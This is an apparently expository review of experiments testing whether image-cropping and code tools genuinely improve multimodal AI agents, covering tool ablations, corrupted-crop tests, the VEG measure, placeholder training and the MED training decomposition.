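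Thyme's biggest apparent benefit from tools is on MathVerse, where turning them off lowers its score by 5.7 points, a net loss of about 220 questions. But when tools were allowed, Thyme called them on only 48 MathVerse questions, and those calls corrected 11 answers. Nearly all of the loss is on questions where it hadn't used a tool, so the instruction not to write code must have disturbed its reasoning in some other way. Even showing a model the description of a tool it may not use can lower its score.

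DeepEyesV2's behaviour changes more visibly when its tools are switched off. Its output falls from 354 to 56 tokens per question on V\* and from 433 to 135 on TreeBench, but rises from 904 to 1,626 on MathVision, another mathematics benchmark. A fall in accuracy on TreeBench could therefore come from shorter reasoning as well as from losing the cropped image. The Pure-Text Reasoner, which writes 205 tokens per question on TreeBench, scores slightly higher there than DeepEyesV2 does with tools.

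### What the tool calls contributed

Guo and colleagues next used another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to review every transcript that contained a tool call. It checked whether the tool's output was new, whether it was correct and whether the agent used it properly. A call counted as a genuine contribution only if it met all three criteria. If the output was correct but repeated what the agent had already worked out, the call counted as redundant confirmation.

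Redundant confirmation was the largest category of DeepEyesV2's tool calls on reading tasks (63.6%), charts (56.6%) and mathematics (47.7%). On photographs, 63.7% of calls failed or contributed nothing. Genuine contributions were most common in mathematics, at 40.4%. Even on questions where calls were labelled genuine contributions, DeepEyesV2 solved 59.7% without tools, and Thyme solved 79.4%.

The researchers checked a random 40% of the labels by hand and found broad agreement on the main categories, but some labels are still odd. The judge labeled all 31 of Thyme's tool calls on V\* genuine contributions, although the calls corrected only one answer and made four correct ones wrong. A crop can supply new and correct information without being needed for the answer, so the labels are better as descriptions of the transcript than as evidence of what caused the result.

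DeepEyesV2 gained more from tools on TreeBench than on any other benchmark. Yet the judge found that 79.2% of its calls there failed or added nothing, and only 3.2%, about 13 calls, made a genuine contribution, which is too few to account for the 78 repaired answers.

### Keeping only the call or only the result

An experiment by Guo and colleagues helps explain this. They edited finished transcripts and had the agent write a new final answer. In the format-only test, they kept the agent's code but replaced the tool's output with an empty placeholder. In the result-only test, they kept the output and deleted the code. The scores below are for DeepEyesV2.

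| Benchmark | Full tool use | Format only | Result only | Tools forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 82.2 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| TreeBench | 41.5 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 33.1 |
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 48.6 |

With an empty result in place of the tool's output, DeepEyesV2 keeps about 5.9 of the 8.4 points that tools seemed to add on TreeBench, and 3.8 of the 4.8 on ChartQA. Most of the benefit on these two benchmarks therefore doesn't depend on seeing the returned image or number at the end. It may come from the reasoning around the call, or from choosing a region to crop. In a transcript with several calls, though, the code of a later call could still carry information from an earlier result.

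MathVerse gives the opposite result. Removing the tool output eliminates the whole gain, and the judge had labelled half of DeepEyesV2's calls there as genuine contributions. This is the study's best evidence that a tool's output improved performance, probably by supplying the results of calculations.

For Thyme, keeping the result preserved the pattern of right and wrong answers slightly better than keeping the code, and Guo and colleagues infer that Thyme depends more on what its tools return. On charts, agreement was 96.3% when the result was kept and 95.9% when the code was kept. But only 16 chart questions contained a call, so there was almost nothing to edit, and these figures are weak evidence about tools. At least 3.5% of the chart answers changed between right and wrong with no tool call involved, which shows how unstable the answers are. In mathematics, where Thyme called tools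 on fewer than 1% of questions, about 10% changed.

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave text models a calculator that returned nothing while they worked, rather than editing transcripts afterwards. They added distracting sentences to the school mathematics problems the models had to solve. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% when it reasoned in words, 86.8% when the prompt imposed a tool-calling format without any tools, 76.6% with a working calculator, and 48.8% with the calculator that returned nothing.

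They attribute a 38-point loss to the calling protocol and a 28-point recovery to a working calculator. The 38 probably overstates the protocol's effect in normal use, because a model that calls a calculator and gets nothing back does worse than one that does the sum itself. But the experiment shows how much an empty result can hurt an agent that relies on its tool. DeepEyesV2, by contrast, scored slightly higher on V\* with empty results than with real ones.

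Both agents in the study by Guo and colleagues are 7-billion-parameter models from 2025, and some other models benefit more from tools.

### Asking every question five times

*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) deals with some of the instability by sampling five answers to each question with tools allowed and five with tools forbidden. It calls a question "text-easy" if at least four of the five no-tool answers are right, and "text-hard" if at most one is. It excludes the questions in between from the measures that follow.

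Their first measure, mode adaptiveness, is the average of the share of text-easy questions the agent answers without a tool and the share of text-hard questions on which it uses one. An agent that always calls tools scores 50%, as does one that never calls them. Their tool gain is the share of all answers in which the agent calls a tool and gets a text-hard question right. Their tool harm is the share in which it calls a tool and gets a text-easy question wrong.

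They tested four existing agents and their own, Beacon, on HR-Bench 4K, MathVista, TIR-Bench and two tests of visual perception, BLINK and BabyVision. The table gives averages in percent.

| Agent | Accuracy, tools allowed | Accuracy, tools forbidden | Tool use on easy questions | Tool use on hard questions | Tool gain | Tool harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 47.6 | 46.9 | 7 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
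| DeepEyesV2 | 45.7 | 44.9 | 99 | 100 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| CodeV | 47.2 | 46.9 | 22 | 15 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Metis | 52.2 | 52.7 | 27 | 33 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Beacon | 53.5 | 51.6 | 77 | 95 | 9.3 | 6.2 |

Tools changed the four existing agents' accuracy by less than a point on average. Thyme and CodeV, another agent that writes code, used tools more often on the easy questions than on the hard ones. Mode adaptiveness ranged from 46% to 53% for the four existing agents and was 59% for Beacon.

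DeepEyesV2's small benefit from tools depends on a single benchmark, BabyVision, where it scored 11.4% with tools and 1.4% without. Thyme scored 11.6% there without tools. DeepEyesV2's 1.4% suggests that the ban on tools itself disrupted its answers. If BabyVision is left out, tools lower DeepEyesV2's average by about 1.5 points. They lower its score by more than four points on TIR-Bench, which Li and colleagues designed to reward tool use.

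Tool gain and tool harm, as defined here, also partly reflect chance. A question that an agent gets right 30% of the time, with or without tools, has a 53% chance of counting as text-hard. If the agent then calls a useless tool, it will still be right 30% of the time, and those correct answers add to the tool gain. Similarly, questions that the agent usually gets right add to the tool harm when it calls a tool and happens to answer wrong. An agent that calls tools constantly will therefore score high on both measures, and on a difficult benchmark the gain can exceed the harm even if the tools do nothing. The difference in accuracy with and without tools doesn't have this bias.

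### Rewarding only the calls that are needed

Developers can try to reduce needless tool calls by changing the reward. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained Metis with two separate rewards, one mainly for correct answers and one for making fewer tool calls. The second reward is 1/(T + 1) for an attempt with T tool calls, and is compared only among correct attempts, so a wrong answer gains nothing from using few calls. They report that tool calls fell to 2%, against 98% with standard GRPO, while accuracy rose.

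Wang, Shi and colleagues found higher rates on their benchmarks, from 16% of answers on BabyVision to 54% on TIR-Bench. Metis was also slightly more accurate with its tools forbidden. It had the best no-tool score of the five models but gained almost nothing from the tool calls it still made.

Beacon's reward is meant to distinguish needless tool calls from necessary ones. During RL, the model attempts each question eight times. A correct answer earns 1, unless it used code and another attempt succeeded without code, in which case it earns 0.25. A small additional reward covers formatting.

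The effect on a code-using answer depends on the rest of the group. Suppose four attempts are correct without code and four are correct with it. The average reward is 0.625, so GRPO makes the code-using answers less likely even though they are correct. If only one attempt succeeds without code, two succeed with it and the others fail, the average is about 0.19. The correct code-using answers are slightly above that average, so GRPO still makes them more likely.

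A second mechanism applies when all eight attempts at a question fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves the question with code and writes a hint that describes the method without giving the answer. Beacon tries again with the hint, and training treats the new attempts as answers to the original question. As a result, about 40% of these groups of attempts produced a useful training signal.

The researchers trained the model with and without each part, starting each time from the same fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B. These are the average accuracies on the five benchmarks.

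| Training | Tools allowed | Tools forbidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 52.02 | 51.85 | +0.17 |
| Standard GRPO | 52.25 | 51.40 | +0.86 |
| GRPO with the new reward | 53.25 | 52.24 | +1.01 |
| GRPO with hints | 52.94 | 51.82 | +1.12 |
| Both (Beacon) | 53.53 | 51.57 | +1.96 |

This is modest evidence that training can increase the benefit of tools. Compared with standard GRPO, Beacon gains 1.3 points with tools and only 0.2 without them, so the wider gap isn't just a result of weaker unaided reasoning. The last step, adding hints to the new reward, is less convincing because it raises the score with tools by 0.3 points but lowers the score without them by 0.7, so most of the further widening comes from the lower score without tools. Wang, Shi and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences this small could also come from random variation between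 runs.

After fine-tuning alone, tools added 3.7 points on HR-Bench and 3.6 on TIR-Bench but lowered scores by about three points each on MathVista and BabyVision. In the finished Beacon, they add 2.9 points on HR-Bench and 3.7 on TIR-Bench, and they slightly improve scores on the other two. Further training seems to have made tools less harmful on tasks they didn't suit, without making them much more useful elsewhere.

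Beacon still calls tools on 77% of the easy questions. The researchers also tried a stronger version of the reward. They forced an extra group of attempts without code, and if even one succeeded, they treated the question as one that didn't need tools. The model largely stopped writing code, and its scores on V\* and HR-Bench fell substantially. With that many attempts, one lucky success could mark a question as easy even if the model would usually fail it without a tool.

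## Corrupting the images that tools return

Switching off an agent's tools also changes its prompt and its reasoning, so a lower score doesn't prove that the cropped images mattered. A researcher can keep the prompt and the tool call the same by letting the agent call the tool as usual and then returning the wrong image. If the agent requests a close-up of a shop sign and receives a patch of pavement, it has still chosen a region, explained the choice and received an image. Its score should fall if it relies on what the crop shows, but stay about the same if it benefits only from making the call.

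The format-only test on DeepEyesV2 was a version of this approach, but it emptied the tool results in finished transcripts. An agent that receives a corrupted image while it is still working can also react to it, for example by trying again.

### Three routes to an answer

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind. It describes a tool call with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each cause to its direct effects. The picture and the question lead to a tool action, the action leads to a returned image, and all four can affect the answer.

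The graph has three routes to the answer. The agent can answer directly from the original picture, or it can use what the returned image shows, which is the purpose of the tool. The third route goes straight from the action to the answer, regardless of what image comes back. For instance, writing "zoom in on the rubber glove" might make a model more confident that the glove is rubber.

Wang, Peng and colleagues tested six open agents. DeepEyes, Mini-o3 and Pixel Reasoner (another agent trained with RL to inspect regions) all start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and call a ready-made zoom tool. Two newer general models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, also call a ready-made zoom tool, while Thyme writes code to crop images. The benchmarks were V\*, both versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of 1,919 multiple-choice questions about detailed real-world scenes.

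They intervened at three levels: on the whole policy (tools or no tools), on every image returned during a run, and on a single returned image. Intervening at the first level gave these percentage-point differences in accuracy between each agent with and without tools.

| Agent | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
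| Thyme | +3.0 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +6.3 |
| Pixel Reasoner | +3.6 | −0.4 | +4.2 | +7.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +4.4 | 0.0 | −1.6 | +6.8 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.9 | +5.0 | +3.8 | +11.7 | −3.7 |
| Mini-o3 | +5.5 | +4.8 | +5.8 | +21.3 | +11.9 |

DeepEyes scores 83.3% on V\* with or without tools, while Mini-o3 scores 33.7% on VisualProbe without tools and 55.0% with them. The prompt could also affect both comparisons, because the no-tool condition replaced each agent's usual instructions with a generic request to reason step by step.

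### Replacing every crop

At the second level, the tool replaced each crop that an agent requested with a region of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. The agent could call the tool again, up to a limit of 12 calls, and a run that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. Wang, Peng and colleagues also tried returning a plain black image on V\*. The table shows accuracy on V\* in percent, and the last column shows how many random-crop runs reached the limit.

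| Agent | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Black images | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 53.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 61.8 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 − 5.5 = 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 84.8 |

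DeepEyes calls its tool on most questions, so its steady score is good evidence that the crops rarely determine its answers. Thyme's steady score is much weaker evidence, because the model averaged about 0.1 calls per question on V\* and so there were hardly any crops to replace.

The other three agents' scores fell sharply. Mini-o3's score fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, and two more runs with different random seeds gave 22.5% and 24.6%. On VisualProbe, where tools had helped Mini-o3 most, its score fell from 55.0% to 2.4%.

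The agents responded differently to corrupted images on a V\* question about what a glove is made of. DeepEyes received an image of random coloured noise and wrote that the glove in it indeed looked like rubber. Qwen3-VL-8B received a black image, apologized for a technical problem and answered from the original picture. Mini-o3 received a random crop, concluded that it had missed the glove and drew a new box.

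When the tool returned random crops, Mini-o3 averaged 9.1 calls per question instead of 2.1, and most runs ended at the limit with no answer. Calling the tool again would be sensible if it worked. Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose from 1.1 calls to 6.5. It did better with black images than with random crops, probably because a black image is easier to recognize as a fault. Only 26.2% of its runs with black images reached the limit.

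### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

To find out how much of the drop in accuracy came from unfinished runs, Wang, Peng and colleagues repeated the random-crop test on V\*, but told each agent that reached the call limit that it had no more calls and must answer immediately. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 38.2% to 69.6%. For these two agents, about two thirds of the original drop came from runs that never produced an answer. Mini-o3 recovered only to 36.6%, roughly the accuracy of random guessing on V\*.

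The loss of useful visual evidence can explain only a small part of the remaining shortfall, though Wang, Peng and colleagues take the shortfall as a sign of that loss. The agents still had the original picture, and without any tools they score between 82% and 84%. If the random crops had merely deprived Mini-o3 of information, its score should have fallen by 5.5 points, to about 82.3%. It fell another 45.7 points below that. The false crops, and the long history of failed attempts that followed them, must have misled the agent or disrupted its reasoning.

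The drop in accuracy when crops are corrupted doesn't measure how much the real crops help. On HR-Bench 4K, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 80.1% both with and without tools, but only 59.3% when the tools return random crops. Its answers depend on the images it receives, even though the real crops give it no net benefit.

Tools can mislead agents without any deliberate corruption. *ToolGate* (2026) prompts Qwen3-VL-30B for its best answer before and after each tool call. In 309 cases, the model's answer before the call was right and the tool returned something false. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%).

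The choice of replacement image also matters. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tests two commercial models on a benchmark of small targets in crowded scenes, corrupting the images their tools return in several ways.

| Returned image | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Real crop | 31.2 | 56.0 |
| Random crop | 23.7 | 25.7 |
| Mosaic | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Blurred crop | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| Black image | 8.3 | 12.0 |

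Blurring and mosaics keep the coarse content of the crop, so the steep fall in scores suggests that both models rely on its fine detail. Random crops lower scores much less, and both models score higher with them than with no tools. This may be because a random crop sometimes contains the target, so *VisualNeedle* includes a version that keeps the target out of the random crops. These results also show that dependence on crops isn't limited to small open models.

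*Reframe* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which the agent must answer without making another call after it sees the returned image. Every model receives the same ready-made crop call and accompanying text, and only the image differs. It might show the region that contains the answer or a random region of the same size. *Reframe* measures the reduction in errors relative to uninformative images, which accounts for models that already score well having less room to improve. This design isolates the value of the image but doesn't test whether the agent would have chosen a useful region itself.

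### The effect of a single crop

Wang, Peng and colleagues also measured the value of individual crops in the agents' own runs. They paused the agent, added the marker that opens its final answer and read the probability it gave to each option. The "probability gap" is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one. If the agent gives "rubber" 60% and "leather" 30%, and rubber is right, the gap is 0.3.

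They measured this gap before a call, after the real crop, and after a random crop in its place. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the rise in the gap after the real crop minus the rise after the random one. The agent's reasoning and tool call are the same in both cases, so any effect of merely making the call cancels out.

For DeepEyes on V\*, a call with the real crop raised the gap by 0.412 on average, which looks like a large benefit. The same call with a random crop raised it by 0.359. The VEG is therefore

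0.412 − 0.359 = 0.053

and about 87% of the apparent benefit has nothing to do with choosing the right region. Some of it may come from the measurement. DeepEyes usually calls a tool before answering, so making it answer before the call may produce an unusually uncertain reading.

| Agent | Rise after real crop | Rise after random crop | Mean VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero | Calls made when the gap was already above 0.95 |
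|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 37% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 64% |

Qwen3-VL-8B makes most of its calls when it already strongly favours the right answer, and those crops add almost nothing. On the remaining calls, the average VEG is 0.55, so the crop often determines the answer. Mini-o3's calls become less useful as a run goes on, with VEG falling from 0.104 for the first call to 0.011 for the fourth and later ones.

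Wang, Peng and colleagues describe DeepEyes as "structurally inactive", meaning that its crops contribute little in any circumstances. That fits the 81% of calls that had almost no effect, but it is too strong for the rest. When DeepEyes wasn't already confident, its average VEG on V\* was 0.10, slightly above Mini-o3's 0.08. The description fits better on HR-Bench 4K, where DeepEyes's overall mean VEG was −0.011.

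The random-crop column also helps explain the collapse in the previous experiment. A single false crop didn't reduce the average gap for any of the three agents. On average, Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B seem to cope with one bad image but fail when every attempt to correct it returns another bad one.

### Which runs produce the gain

Wang, Peng and colleagues used these measurements to sort each run into one of four groups. The first group contains runs with no tool call. The second, "calling without looking", contains runs where the gap was above 0.95 before the first call or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. The third, "looking without planning", contains runs where at least one crop helped, but the agent either kept calling the tool after the gap had passed 0.95 or used up its calls. They label the remaining runs "calibrated".

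The table gives each group's share of runs on V\*. The number in brackets is the group's contribution to the overall gain from tools, in percentage points. It equals the group's share multiplied by the average difference between its accuracy with tools and its accuracy without them.

| Agent | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
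| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated runs account for the whole gain. They make up 20.9% of runs, and tools raised their accuracy by 36.2 points, which adds 7.6 points to overall accuracy. For Mini-o3, calibrated runs account for 60% of the gain. The pattern was similar on HR-Bench 4K, where calibrated runs contributed 4.4 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 5.0 points and 3.4 of Mini-o3's 4.8.

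The labels have some independent support. The agent had already written its final answer before it called the tool in about 58% of the runs classed as calling without looking, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

But the sorting is partly circular. VEG measures movement towards the correct answer, so a crop that pushes the agent towards a wrong one has a negative VEG. If that is the only crop, the run counts as calling without looking, even though the agent looked and was misled. This seems to happen, since even the best crop had an average VEG of −0.43 in the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong. Only about 9% of its answers were wrong, so this can't account for most of the 70.7%, but it keeps harmful crops out of the calibrated group and so makes that group look better.

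Some of the contributions are also tiny. The +0.5 for DeepEyes's calibrated runs is a single question. Wang, Peng and colleagues left VisualProbe out of the four-group breakdown because its open-ended answers have no fixed options to compare. Mini-o3 gained the most on that benchmark.

### Rewarding crops that contain the answer

Wang, Peng and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes the wasted calls, but they didn't train a model to test this. In an earlier study, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) corrupted the crops of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner while keeping the agents' written reasoning fixed. They then trained their own model, SCCM, with a different reward and repeated the tests.

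They used three kinds of visual corruption: a region that barely overlapped the one requested, random noise, and a mask over the target. In a fourth test, they left the images unchanged and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the reasoning. The table shows the change in V\* accuracy, in percentage points.

| Agent | Wrong region | Noise | Target masked | Mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −0.52 | −0.52 | −13.09 |
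| Pixel Reasoner | −1.64 | +0.55 | −1.09 | −8.20 |
| SCCM | −3.66 | −3.14 | −2.62 | −17.80 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner rely mainly on their text and largely ignore the crops. The small effects of corrupting the crops agree with the random-crop results for the same two agents on V\*. The comparison between corrupted text and corrupted crops is less fair, because GPT-4o was instructed to make the reasoning support one of the wrong options, whereas a crop of the wrong region usually supports no particular option. A doctored crop that showed the glove as leather would be a closer match to the corrupted text.

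Keeping the text fixed when replacing images can also hide an effect of the images. If an agent makes several calls, the reasoning it wrote after a genuine crop may describe what it saw, and that description remains in the text when the crop is replaced. For this reason, Wang, Peng and colleagues let their agents write new reasoning after each corrupted image. The problem is probably small in Liu and colleagues' study, where agents averaged about one call per question.

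SCCM's training adds a reward for the crop itself. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, tries to answer the question from the crops alone. If it answers correctly, the agent earns a bonus. The fewer image tokens the crops use compared with those from the agent's other attempts, the larger the bonus. When the bonus did not depend on crop size, the agent learned to "crop" the entire picture, and did so twice per question.

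GPT-4o could answer 75.9% of V\* questions from SCCM's crops alone, compared with 41.0% from Pixel Reasoner's and 59.4% from DeepEyes's. Human annotators ranked the crops similarly. The figure was only 28.8% for a model trained from the same starting point with rewards only for accuracy and format, so the new reward seems to be responsible for the better crops.

The agent's dependence on its crops changed much less. SCCM's fall of 3.66 points is statistically significant but amounts to only seven questions. The reported significance level implies that all seven went from right to wrong. Pixel Reasoner had a net loss of three questions, and Liu and colleagues don't test whether the two losses differ. On HR-Bench, returning the wrong region had no significant overall effect on SCCM in either version.

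Three quarters of SCCM's crops on V\* contained enough to answer the question, but the agent was right almost as often when the crop showed something else. A good crop may be redundant if the original picture is already clear enough. That may also be why Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the quality of an agent's crops and its accuracy. SCCM did, however, score 91.1% on V\*, compared with 85.9% for Pixel Reasoner.

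### Training without any returned images

All of these experiments give corrupted images to an agent that has learned to use real crops. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, avoided this mismatch by training a model that never receives real crops. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B twice on the same 65,000 tool-using examples from DeepEyesV2. One version received crops as usual. For the other, they replaced every returned image, in both training and testing, with a short text note that the image output had been skipped.

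The averages below cover V\*, both versions of HR-Bench, a general test called MMStar and two tests of spatial reasoning. The untrained model's averages are calculated from its published scores.

| Model | V\* | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Untrained, with tools | 62.8 | 60.8 |
| Trained with returned crops | 78.5 | 69.8 |
| Trained with placeholders | 78.0 | 71.2 |

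The two trained models perform about equally well, and the one that was never given a crop is slightly ahead on average. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes before the result arrives, describing where to look and what to look for.

The first row suggests a simpler explanation. Both trained models do worse than the untrained model answering directly, so there is no gain over direct answering to attribute to the crops or the text. The unfamiliar tools had lowered the untrained model's score by 13 points, and training recovered only 9 or 10 of them. The placeholder result shows that a model can recover this much without seeing any crops.

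In a smaller experiment with 9,500 examples, all with placeholders, Shao and colleagues removed parts of the text. Keeping both the reasoning and the cropping code gave an average of 73.1% on three benchmarks. Removing only the code lowered the average to 66.3%, and removing only the reasoning lowered it to 61.8%. Removing both gave an average of 71.6% and a V\* score of 79.1%, which was higher than the V\* score with the full text. Shao and colleagues say that the version with both removed falls back on answering directly. The full placeholder version may be mostly answering directly too.

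The coordinates in the code didn't seem to matter either. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on examples with the crop coordinates shuffled between questions, and it averaged 78.6%, compared with 78.3% when trained on the correct coordinates. The model answered directly in this test, without tools, but the result makes it less likely that the text helps by giving the model the exact place to look.

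*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites the placeholder study and the work on random crops as evidence that the images returned by tools often contribute little. That is a fair summary for DeepEyes, but not for Mini-o3 or the Qwen3-VL models. The paper also predicts when a placeholder should be enough by running the tool again on the reduced picture that the model receives, instead of the original file. If the output still corrects the model's answer, the model could in principle do without the crop.

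The placeholder study used one base model and one training run for each main comparison. When Shao and colleagues continued with RL, the model that received real crops stopped calling tools by step 300. At step 800, the placeholder model still called tools on 75% of questions, although it had never received an image from them.

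## Measuring tool effects throughout training

An agent's use of tools can change greatly during RL, as it did in the placeholder experiment. Testing only the finished agent can't show whether a tool helped from the beginning, became useful later or merely stopped hurting performance.

Ma and colleagues therefore tested two models with and without tools at 21 points during training. They published the method, called MED (Measure–Explain–Diagnose), at ICML 2026.

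### Two models and 21 checkpoints

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on the same 14,745 questions, rewarding only correct final answers. Only Qwen3-VL had been trained to crop and zoom before its release. About 54% of the questions came from Thyme's training data and more than a quarter from Mini-o3's. The rest covered documents, charts, mathematics, screenshots and general photographs. The researchers removed training images that were nearly identical to test images.

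Training updated the language model but left the vision encoder frozen, so the encoder produced the same features from a given picture throughout. The models could improve only by using those features better or by choosing better crops.

The researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 80 updates over the 1,600 updates of training, which gave them 21 versions including the untrained model. They tested each version with and without a crop-and-zoom tool on V\*, both versions of HR-Bench and the three levels of VisualProbe. In the condition with the tool, the prompt described it and the model could respond up to five times per question.

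### Splitting the improvement in two

The tool gap at a checkpoint is the score with tools minus the score without them. The score with tools therefore equals the score without tools plus the gap. Subtracting the starting values from both sides gives MED's basic identity:

change with tools = change without tools + change in the tool gap

The last term is the interaction between training and tool access. In the terms of the four conditions, the gap is "tools only − neither" before training and "both − training only" afterwards, so

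change in the tool gap = (both − training only) − (tools only − neither)

Removing the brackets gives the interaction formula. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in percent.

| | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, start | 48.36 | 41.93 | −6.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, end | 63.36 | 65.35 | +1.99 |
| Change | +15.00 | +23.42 | +8.42 |
| Qwen3-VL, start | 52.99 | 61.24 | +8.25 |
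| Qwen3-VL, end | 69.31 | 74.23 | +4.92 |
| Change | +16.32 | +12.99 | −3.33 |

Both models improved by 15 or 16 points without tools. With tools, Qwen2.5-VL improved by 23.4 points, so about 64% of that gain also appears without tools. The other 36% is the change in the gap between its scores with and without tools. At the start of training, tool access lowered its score by 6.4 points, and three quarters of the change in the gap only removed that loss. Ma and colleagues call the starting gap negligible, but it is larger than the noise in their measurements.

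Qwen3-VL improved more without tools than with them. Its tool still helped at the end of training, but by 4.9 points instead of 8.2.

Each of the eight accuracies has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points. Because every condition uses the same questions, the interval for each interaction is probably narrower than ±5 points. Qwen2.5-VL's interaction of +8.4 is therefore clearly positive, while the true value for Qwen3-VL, estimated at −3.3, could be zero. The published intervals come from resampling test results, so they don't cover variation between training runs.

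Ma and colleagues call accuracy without tools the model's "intrinsic capability", but note that it is only a practical measure. Part of its rise may come from familiarity with the test format. Mini-o3's developers also made VisualProbe, which supplies three of the six benchmarks, so many of the training questions probably closely resembled the test questions. The identity also doesn't show whether the model needed tools during training to improve its accuracy without them. Testing that requires training the same model with and without tools.

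### What the tool contribution ratio leaves out

To summarize the whole of training, Ma and colleagues calculate a "tool contribution ratio". They take the size of the change without tools at each checkpoint, ignoring its sign, and add these sizes up over training. They do the same for the change in the tool gap. The ratio is

total change in the gap / (total change without tools + total change in the gap)

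The share of learning progress due to tool effects was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues conclude that over 70% of the progress was intrinsic. On their project page, they attribute roughly 20–30% of the overall improvement to tool effects, and later papers have repeated similar figures.

"Over 70% intrinsic" does not mean that tools supply under 30% of performance, because the ratio leaves out the initial gap between scores with and without tools. If a tool added 30 points at every checkpoint, the gap would never change and the ratio would be zero. Qwen3-VL already scored 61.2% with tools and 53.0% without them before training, and the ratio excludes those 8.2 points.

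Ignoring the sign can also make a fall in the benefit from tools look like a contribution to the improvement. At Qwen3-VL's final checkpoint, that benefit had fallen by 3.3, but the same calculation on the average scores would give 3.3 / (16.3 + 3.3), or a 17% contribution.

The four scores show more directly that tools contributed more to Qwen3-VL's final score than to Qwen2.5-VL's, even though Qwen3-VL has the lower contribution ratio. Qwen3-VL gains 21.2 points from its untrained score without tools to its trained score with them. Tools account for 8.2 of those points if counted before training and 4.9 if counted after. The average of the two, their Shapley value, is 6.6 points, or 31% of the total. Qwen2.5-VL gains 17.0 points, of which tools contribute −6.4 or +2.0 depending on the order, for a Shapley value of −2.2.

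The ratio also depends on the course of training, not just its result. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui and colleagues trained an agent with GRPO and found that the tool gap peaked at 6.4 points at step 125 and later fell to 3.6. The ratio counts this peak, which a comparison of the first and last checkpoints would miss. Ma and colleagues also divide the changes on each benchmark by the largest change on that benchmark before averaging, so a benchmark with small changes can count as much as one with large changes. The ratios are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.20 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.10 to 0.31 for Qwen3-VL.

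A poor starting point can make the change in the gap look very large. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of 2,000 demonstrations with zoom and code tools. The sets differed in the number of calls per tool-using demonstration. They then trained all three models with the same RL. The table applies MED's identity to their results and shows changes over the RL stage in percentage points.

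| Calls per demonstration | Change with tools | Change without tools | Change in the gap | Gap's share of the rise | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +8.3 | +8.0 | +0.3 | 4% | 0.0 |
| Two or three | +20.2 | +8.4 | +11.8 | 58% | −2.9 |
| Four or more | +22.8 | +5.4 | +17.4 | 76% | −2.7 |

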